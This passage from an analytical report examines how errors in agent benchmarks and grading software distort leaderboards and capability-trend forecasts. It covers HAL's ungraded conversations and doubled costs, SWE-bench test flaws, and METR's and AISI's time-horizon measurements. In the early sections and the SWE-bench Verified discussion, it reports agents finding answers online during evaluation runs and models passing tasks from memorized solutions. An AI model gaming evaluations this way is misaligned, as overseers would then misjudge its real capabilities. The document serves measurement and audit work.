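A benchmark's team can prevent most cheating by submitters if it runs the agents itself. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, a team member ran and verified all 13 entries. The drawback is a narrower choice of agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) had 61 submissions to version 2.0 to work with, after excluding three flagged for cheating. Even when the team runs the agents, a model can still look up a solution during the run.

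### Searching thousands of run records

Reading every record by hand takes too long on a large benchmark, but a small sample can miss rare problems. If one attempt in a hundred involves cheating, a random sample of 50 records will include no cheating about 60% of the time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives a similar warning about spot checks and recommends using AI tools to help read the records.

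CAISI reviewed its own runs on the 40 hacking tasks of Cybench and found four cases, three with GPT-5 and one with o3, in which an agent had found the answer online. Meerkat, an auditing system that groups similar records and uses an AI agent to investigate the suspicious groups, later found 16 cases on the same benchmark. The 2026 Meerkat audit also found problems in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. The number of cases an audit finds therefore depends on how it searches and which records it covers, as well as on how common cheating is.

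An automated flag still needs a person to confirm it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined nine HAL configurations for signs that agents could have seen the benchmark's tasks or answers. It treated search results and automatic flags only as leads until an author had checked the source. Two authors independently made 117 judgments and agreed on 90 (77%) before discussing the rest, so even trained readers with the same evidence can disagree about whether a problem exists.

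### Conversations that were never graded

Grading software can produce a false result even when nobody has cheated. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results on HAL and tau2-bench from their published records, without running any agent. Liu also worked with Han on the scaffold reruns described earlier.

The largest scoring error on HAL was in the airline part of tau-bench. HAL had tested nine models there in both a specialist scaffold, Tool-Calling, and its own Generalist scaffold. The Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Readers could easily have concluded that a general scaffold performs much worse than a specialist one.

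The gap arose in the following way:

1. The agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes flight reservations in a database.
2. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, but only after the conversation has formally ended. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
3. The Generalist does its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless it has already transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually does not send the stop signal.
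4. The conversation therefore never formally ends, and the grader never runs.
5. The software stores the ungraded conversation with a score of zero, which looks the same as a failure.

The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions from the ungraded conversations in the original environment and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. The Generalist's score on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which erased Tool-Calling's 13-point lead.

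Much of this gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. The benchmark passes an agent on such a task if the database is still intact at the end, even if the agent did very little. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. But in all 23 ungraded conversations that passed those tasks, Liu found that the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had recorded real successes as failures. The correction also makes the comparison between the two scaffolds fairer, because the same lenient rule now applies to both.

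The size of the error varied among models. The table shows six of the nine, with scores on the 41 tasks:

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, fully graded | Generalist's gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% | 0.53 |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% | 0.90 |
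| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% | 1.05 |

Each Generalist score is based on 40 to 82 conversations and has a sampling error of about 4 to 8 points, so the differences between models are approximate. Still, a forecaster could not have corrected the published scores by adding one fixed offset for the scaffold. At 1.5 logits a year, the corrections in the table range from less than three months of progress to more than eight months.

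The leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* marks all 26 entries as verified, meaning HAL's team reproduced the results. This check could not reveal the error, because rerunning the same software would leave the same kind of conversation ungraded.

### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL also counted some costs twice. Its logging software recorded certain model calls twice, once for the wrapper program and once for the request inside it, and HAL added both. Liu found that the reported token use was exactly twice the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, HAL lists the run of Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort in Tool-Calling at $149.98, but it cost $74.99.

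The cost error makes comparisons between agents unfair because it varies with the scaffold and the model's provider. On SciCode, all ten runs in one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs in the other two showed about double the correct cost. An agent can therefore look twice as expensive as another that cost the same.

The doubled costs may also affect research that reuses HAL's data. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues compares scaffolds after adjusting for HAL's prices. Unless they corrected the prices, a scaffold with doubled costs would look less cost-effective than it is. A factor of two is too small to explain the hundredfold savings they found in the strongest cases, but it could change their estimates for scaffolds that differ less.

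A third error makes the records harder to audit. To work out the correct final database, the grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the software adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution. An auditor who read only the list of actions would credit the agent with steps the grader took.

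Liu reported all three problems on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers confirmed them and added warnings to the leaderboard in early October. By 3 November they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived scores. Anyone who copied the numbers earlier, or downloads only the archive, will not see the warnings.

### When a new grader changes old scores

Benchmark teams sometimes re-grade saved runs after they improve a grader, to keep old and new entries comparable. Liu tested re-grading on three parts of tau2-bench and got a different result on each.

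For the banking part, the team announced the grader change and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. In the runs that Liu re-graded, the new grader turned some failures into passes and no passes into failures, as the team had intended. It still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

In the airline part, the team changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. It listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparability. When Liu applied the new criteria to four older models' runs, the scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. A trend line that joined old airline scores to new ones would present these shifts as changes in the models.

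In the telecom part, the re-grading software misidentified the type of run in four files and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The software printed warnings about individual steps, but it finished normally and reported a score. A forecaster would probably notice a fall that large, but a similar fault that lowered a score by 5 points would look like an ordinary difference between models.

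Repairing a benchmark can also leave the order of agents mostly unchanged. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its repaired version, 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958.

### Errors in SWE-bench's tests

Each project's developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified to check their own fixes. These tests can accept a wrong solution because they cover too little, or reject a correct one because they require details missing from the task description.

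In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong solutions that had passed the original tests. They used language models to write extra tests for code that those tests had not exercised. They also generated solutions that looked right but contained subtle faults, and wrote tests to catch those faults. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions without the conversion passed.

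The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. This drop of 0.81 logits equals six and a half months of progress at 1.5 logits a year. Yu and colleagues revised the new tests that seemed to require one particular solution, but some of the rejected solutions may still have been correct.

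Dong and colleagues used these stronger tests to check whether the SWE-bench Verified ranking is meaningful near the top. For the median agent in the top 30, the tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that had passed. The rejection rate varied among agents by about 2 points, so errors in the original tests are larger than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separate neighbours in the ranking.

Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. When Dong and colleagues removed the same share of each agent's passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, so the reversals are not evidence that the original tests had favoured the wrong agents. The order of neighbours was already mostly noise, and any change of this size would reshuffle it.

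The original tests could not statistically distinguish the best agent from 22 others in the top 30. The stronger tests narrowed this leading group to five agents. Better tests can therefore show which agents are among the best, even if they cannot rank agents with similar scores.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, using only the original test results. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 differed significantly. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, which left 164 of the 500 tasks to separate them. On the larger SWE-bench Test set, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, so part of the problem is having too few tasks.

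The 2-point variation among agents matters little for a trend. Near a score of 78%, it equals about 0.12 logits, or one month of progress. A false-pass rate that all agents share can matter more, because correcting for it lowers high scores by more logits than low ones. If 17.7% of passes were wrong for every agent, scores of 40% and 80% would be corrected to 33% and 66%, and the gain between them would shrink from 1.79 logits to 1.37. A trend fitted to the published scores would then be nearly a third too steep. However, Yu and colleagues checked only the top 30 agents, and older, weaker agents may have a different rate.

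### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests or descriptions, and models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in their training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some solutions from memory.

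Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6% on the full benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. This rise of 0.7 logits a year was less than half the earlier rate, and a forecaster could have mistaken it for a slowdown in the models' progress. Memorized solutions instead raise scores, because they let a model pass tests whose requirements cannot be inferred from the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

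OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of software engineers counted 249. The best models had already passed 587 tasks (80.3%). Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so these models must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks therefore raise scores, for example because their tests accept incomplete work, while others lower them.

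Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Forecasters therefore cannot remove the faulty tasks from older results and refit the trend.

### Why audits do not give an overall error rate

An audit can prove that a score is wrong, but it usually can't show how many other scores are wrong, because auditors rarely choose cases at random. Entries at the top of a leaderboard attract more attention, including from rivals who would gain from their removal. OB-1 was in first place when Monk Z examined it, and a similar agent in fortieth place might have gone unnoticed. The share of proven cheating among leading entries could therefore be higher or lower than the share on the whole leaderboard.

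The same caution applies to OpenAI's 59.4%. Its engineers examined tasks that a strong model often failed, and a faulty test is a common reason for failure, so the figure can't be applied to the other 362 tasks. The audit does show that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty.

Some audits give an error rate for the set they cover. Yu and colleagues tested all the passing solutions of 30 agents, and Buchanan and colleagues checked every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. But neither rate measures how often errors occur on other benchmarks. Liu expects more grading errors elsewhere because other benchmarks combine similar components, but says this is an inference from how the software works, not a survey result. Liu could study HAL and tau2-bench only because they publish their records, and leaderboards that don't may have more or fewer errors.

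Auditors also make mistakes. Liu's first report on HAL missed 73 Generalist conversations because the evidence that the grader had scored them was in the middle of the record instead of at the end. Liu later corrected the figures.

To estimate an error rate for leaderboards in general, auditors would need to randomly sample entries from many leaderboards and obtain full records for each entry. Even if they checked 60 random entries and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

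## Trends estimated again under different conditions

Audits rarely show how much an error would change a forecast. Fitting the same trend twice, with one measurement choice changed, tests this more directly. AISI varied the token budget, and METR varied its tasks, software and statistical model. AISI's larger budget greatly changed both the slope and the level of the trend, while most of METR's modelling choices mainly changed the level.

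### Cyber horizons at two token budgets

AISI measures time horizons on a suite of hacking exercises. The task lengths come from timed attempts by human experts for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI reports the 80% horizon, while METR usually quotes the 50% horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the frontier time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

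AISI later compared trends at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Agents attempt each task, and AISI records how many tokens each run used.
2. For a given limit, a run counts as a success only if the agent solved the task within that limit.
3. For each model, AISI fits a logistic curve, as METR does, and reads off the 80% horizon. A penalty in the fit discourages extreme curves.
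4. AISI fits an exponential trend through the horizons of the frontier models.

For models released in the year before the study, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

A factor of 7 is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. This conversion is only illustrative, because AISI fitted the 4.7 months to models released since late 2024, while the 60% refers to a later and shorter period. The slope also depends on the budget. If 4.7 months were the right doubling time at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper would double every 2.9 months, and the same factor of 7 would equal only 8 months of progress.

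The difference in slope matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The table shows when the frontier would reach an 80% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work, if these rates continued. In the last row, a hypothetical evaluator used the smaller budget a year ago and now uses the larger one.

| Token limit behind the scores | Doubling time | Time until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million throughout | 4.7 months | 30 months |
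| 50 million throughout | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| 2.5 million a year ago, 50 million now | 2.2 months | 8 months |

The mixed series is steeper than either consistent series, as in the worked example with two scaffolds. The two consistent forecasts are 20 months apart, although they are based on the same models.

### How firm the 60% is

The 14-hour figure exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Agents also fail very rarely at larger budgets, which is why AISI had earlier kept the limit low. A penalized fit can still produce an estimate when there are few failures, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

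The 2-hour figure is also hard to interpret. Even under the smaller limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. A model with that record could have an 80% horizon of 2 hours only if it failed enough shorter tasks to lower the whole fitted curve. The horizon would then be a poor measure of how the model handles long tasks.

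AISI gives one other example, a recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the larger token budget. The frontier horizon was 3 times as long as this model's at the smaller budget and 3.5 times as long at the larger one. These two models alone would make the trend only about 14% steeper, so most of the 60% increase must come from other models in the fit, probably older ones that gained less from extra tokens. Forecasters should treat the 60% as a rough estimate. The evidence that the trend gets steeper is stronger, because AISI's score curves also show newer models making better use of large budgets.

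A separate study also found that a larger token budget raises the time horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens per task instead of 2 million, its 50% horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found for models since 2024. In both studies the horizon grew somewhat more slowly than the budget, rising 3.4-fold with five times the tokens at Lyptus and 7-fold with twenty times the tokens at AISI. The Lyptus result is for one model, so it can't show whether a larger budget also changes the slope of the trend.

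### METR's new task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon measurements. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

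METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for recent ones rose:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
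| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

This pattern makes the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons grow 26% faster. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

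METR fitted the old and new trends to slightly different sets of models, but that probably didn't contribute to the change. The seven models in the table have estimates from both versions, and a line fitted to them gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old estimates and 138 days with the new ones, which is also 26% faster growth.

About three quarters of the change in that seven-model trend comes from the two versions of GPT-4. They are the earliest points, far from the average date, so they strongly affect the slope. Their horizons are only a few minutes long, so a change of two to five minutes is proportionally large. A forecaster who checks only the newest models for measurement problems can therefore miss the errors that most affect the trend.

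The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR did not re-test the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both trends, which kept the early end of the line in place. GPT-4 is also closer to the middle of this longer series, where a changed score has less effect on the slope.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things. It considers the new suite better and accepts the change. The new suite made recent estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

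### The change of software by itself

METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, to separate the effect of the software, including its scaffolds and prompts, from the effect of the new tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more tasks in Vivaria, which METR considers reasonable evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

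A line through these five models has a doubling time of 122 days in Vivaria and 105 days in Inspect, so growth looks 16% faster with Inspect. But four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest of the five, and its intervals in the two programs overlap widely. On the new tasks, GPT-4o's horizons in the two programs differed by about a minute, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were nearly identical. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes in version 1.1.

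### Statistical choices in METR's model

METR's March 2026 correction removed a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had exaggerated the difference between old and new models by making the curves shallower. A strong model's 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve reaches it later, so the estimated horizon was too long. The estimate was too short for weak models, whose 50% point lies among the shortest tasks.

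In a review the same month, METR tested other choices that seemed equally reasonable. One experiment changed only the results on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, which Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed. When METR counted all those attempts as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length.

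METR then tried about ten other ways to relate success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional slips. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The same change in method can therefore move forecasts based on 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions.

METR's standard model estimates a separate steepness, β, for each agent, so errors in β can make the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons diverge. The alternative that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks used one β for all agents. This makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so both have the same doubling time. Fithian also obtained better predictions than METR's standard model by letting difficulty depend more flexibly on human time.

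Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because overestimates are more likely to end up at the top, as with the highest scores on a leaderboard. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

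To estimate how much errors in its task lengths affect the horizons, METR added extra random errors, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a data set without errors. This suggests that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower. METR calls the result very uncertain, because adding the same amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

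The choice of tasks can matter as much as the statistics. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could have seen those tasks in training. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut that of Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model, by about 40%, from 12 hours to about 7. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate.

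Most of these choices lower the newest models' 50% horizons more than the older ones', which slightly flattens the trend. Suppose a better curve cuts the newest horizon by 35%, and the cut shrinks steadily to zero for models three years older. The doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 142. The lower starting point would delay a forecast by 2.7 months, and the slower growth would add about 11 days for each further doubling.

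### Where the task suite stops measuring

The most capable models METR tests now exceed the range that version 1.1 can measure reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, it also added a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. No task in the suite took a person more than 30 hours. Beyond that length, there are no data on how quickly a model's success rate falls, so the fitted horizon depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

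Faisal reports a 3.6-month doubling time from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used a new suite with much longer tasks. That is about 110 days, which a forecaster could read as a speed-up from the 131 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023, or as a slowdown from the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. To find out whether progress has changed pace, one would have to estimate the trend on both suites using the same models over the same period.

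The new suite also includes more open-ended work, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The steady exponential trend therefore mainly describes tasks with a checkable answer and may not hold for research judgment.

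### Rising spending or better models

METR's trend may also partly reflect larger budgets. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the recent progress comes from inference scaling, which means using more computation each time a model does a task. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over many users, but they pay for inference on every task. If inference costs rise relative to the cost of human labour as time horizons lengthen, agents will end up costing as much as people, and progress on tasks they can do for less will slow.

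Ord's evidence comes from METR's curves of time horizon against spending per task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives the cost of having a model do work that takes a human an hour. For GPT-5, this was about $13 on 45-minute tasks but about $120 on two-hour tasks, roughly the hourly rate METR's chart assumes for a human engineer. For o3, it was about $350 at its longest horizon. Across models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence. It covers few models, and METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of the older o1.

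Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on larger tasks and inference scaling, replies that rising spending is a warning sign only if it rises relative to the cost of having a human do the same work. He expects an agent's cost to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, and then much faster for each further gain. A better model stays proportional up to longer tasks. Greenblatt illustrates this with invented data and says only that progress in 2025 probably came mostly from this kind of improvement. One exception may be the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably gained from spending much more relative to human cost.

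Ord replied under Greenblatt's post that METR's curves don't look quite like this. Horizons grow faster than spending in the early part of the curves, which would strengthen Greenblatt's case for treating that part separately. But the curves of several OpenAI models cross, so a newer model can cost more than an older one for the same horizon.

Greenblatt objected that METR's curves come from cutting off long runs early, so they understate what agents can do with small budgets. GPT-5, for example, sometimes held back part of its work until its budget had almost run out. Ord accepted this point, which makes his figures for hourly costs less reliable because they depend on the shape of the curves.

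AISI's trends provide a test that neither of them used. With the limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Each doubling halved the tokens an agent could use per hour of human work, so agents progressed rapidly without a rising limit. This supports Greenblatt's view, at least for hacking tasks. The test is imperfect because newer models may cost more per token, and older ones may have stopped well below the limit.

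AISI's runs at the larger limit cost less than $60 each. For a task that takes an expert 14 hours, that is at most about $4 per hour of the expert's time. If these costs are typical, spending could grow many times over before it reached a professional's wage.

The steeper trend at 50 million tokens supports part of Ord's argument, because some of the newest models' advantage appears only when someone pays for long runs. MIRI also found that newer models made use of larger inference budgets and scored higher at a given budget, though the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

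The disagreement matters most when agents are already fairly expensive. If an agent costs a tenth as much as a person and that share doubles with every doubling of the horizon, the agent will cost as much as a person after 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months each. If the share stays constant, cost will not limit the trend. A forecaster can tell these cases apart by plotting the agent's cost as a share of human cost next to the horizon.

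### Which choices moved the trend most

The table ranks the choices by how much each changes the slope. The last two slope figures are based on the same assumption as before, that the effect shrinks steadily with a model's age, from its full size for the newest model to zero for models three years older.

| Change in measurement or fitting | Growth rate | Horizons of recent models |
|---|---|---|
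| METR's trend fitted from 2024 instead of 2019 | +122% | No change |
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million (AISI) | About +60% | About 7 times as long |
| New tasks and software (METR, since 2023) | +26% | +7% to +55% |
| New software alone (METR, five models) | +16% | −17% to +34% |
| WeirdML tasks instead of METR's (since 2023) | −10% | About 3 times as long |
| Another success curve (METR) | About −7% | Up to −35% |
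| Correction of March 2026 (METR) | About −4% | Up to −20% |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so only large differences in rank mean much. AISI's estimated doubling time at 2.5 million tokens stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. A shift of about 10% in the growth rate could therefore come from a single model.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3 months (131 days) for a similar period. But it estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate of 12. The choice of task suite therefore matters more for forecasting when agents will reach a particular horizon than for estimating the growth rate.

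The starting date of the fit has the largest effect on the slope, though it is not a mismatch between scores, and METR's faster recent trend may be a real acceleration. AISI's estimate of the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens likewise fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which changed the growth rate more than the bigger token budget did.

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, so reaching 160 hours would take 4.9 more doublings. At METR's trend since 2023, that would take 27 months from the model's release according to the old task suite and 21 months according to the new one. The estimate also depends on which years are included in the trend. Using only the new suite, a trend fitted from 2019 gives 32 months, and one fitted from 2024 gives 14. Even if every score is corrected, a forecast that doesn't justify its starting year can still be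 wrong by a year and a half.

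## Forecasts checked against what happened

Several forecasts of agent benchmark scores have now reached their target dates. Comparing them with the actual scores gives a rough idea of how much of the error came from incomparable scores and how much from misjudging the pace of progress.

### Two forecasts for one benchmark

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified scores in two ways. Their low forecast used only scores from their own simple scaffold, while their high forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. Both followed the same two steps:

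1. Fit a straight line through the Chatbot Arena ratings of the best models at each date. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, based on users' votes.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score, using all the models and not just the best ones.

With t for the release date, the two steps are:

rating = c·t + d

logit(score) = m·rating + n

Substituting the first equation into the second makes the logit of the score a straight line in t, with slope m·c. As with the earlier trend lines, changing the scaffold between old and new models can bias this slope. Going through the rating helps because almost every frontier model has one, while few have agent scores.

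Pimpale and colleagues chose the method after testing six alternatives on 38 older models. They fitted each method to the earlier models and used it to predict the scores of the later ones. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for frontier models, compared with 12.5 for predictions from the release date alone. But the six benchmarks consisted of questions that models answer without a scaffold, so the test could not reveal errors caused by scaffolds. Some of the forecasts were also for only two months ahead.

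The next table compares the forecasts with the outcomes for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January 2026.

| | Low forecast (one simple scaffold) | High forecast (mixed scaffolds) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the data | 33% | 62.2% |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's own score) |
| Error | 1.1 logits too low | 0.5 logits too high |
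| Forecast date for 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Score above 90% | By September 2026 | April 2026 |

The low forecast was for models in a plain common scaffold, so the fairest comparison is with mini-SWE-agent. The 77.8% comes from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, which collects published results. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* lists 76.2% for the same model and scaffold, so the choice of run makes little difference. The high forecast was for the best publicly reported score. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gives this as Anthropic's 80.9%, just ahead of OpenAI's 80.0% for GPT-5.2. Swapping the two outcomes would make both forecasts' errors about 0.2 logits larger.

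The two forecasts were much further apart than the two outcomes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in the simple and tuned scaffolds differed by 1.2 logits. The forecasts for January 2026 differed by 1.7 logits, so the higher forecast line was probably steeper, as one would expect if the tuned scores came mostly from newer, higher-rated models. By then, the actual gap between the common scaffold and the developer's score had shrunk to 0.2 logits.

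If Pimpale and colleagues had added a constant 1.2 logits to the low forecast, their high forecast would have been 80%, almost exactly right. That would have been partly luck, because the low forecast was too low and 1.2 logits would have overstated the advantage of tuned scaffolds, which had shrunk, so the two errors would have cancelled.

The low forecast may have been wrong partly because the simple scaffold understated what models could do at the start. Anthropic's own score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 49.0%, according to Donahue, compared with 33% in the simple scaffold. The scaffold stopped after 50 messages, and the 33% may also belong to the older June version of the model. Raising the whole low forecast by these 16 points would have given 70% for January 2026 and removed about three fifths of the error.

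Faster progress in the models is another possible reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in SWE-agent, almost the same as in the simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 78.2% in SWE-agent, a gain of nearly 2 logits in at most a year and a half, while the low forecast assumed about 1 logit a year. SWE-agent may have changed in the meantime, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The high forecast was more accurate about when a model would reach 90% than about the January score. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about a month after the forecast's central date and well within its 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. That accuracy depends on one model, though. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, had a self-reported score of 87.6%, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of the directory There's An AI For That.

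The low forecast's date was at least 16 months too late. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol above 96%. But scores this high no longer measure only coding skill, because a model that scores 97% fails just 15 of the 500 tasks and so must pass at least 67 of the 82 in which OpenAI's engineers found serious faults.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on two other benchmarks. For Cybench, the hacking tasks, they predicted 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with better elicitation by January 2026, and the best score was 82%. The two forecasts are 0.5 logits apart, but even the higher one was 0.9 logits too low. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research problems, they predicted 0.73 on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. They had expected models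 to reach 1 around December 2026, but warned that their method did not account for the growing use of computation during a task and might be too conservative.

### Time horizons inferred from other benchmarks

METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it skips some models. Forecasters have therefore tried to infer horizons from benchmark scores that are already public.

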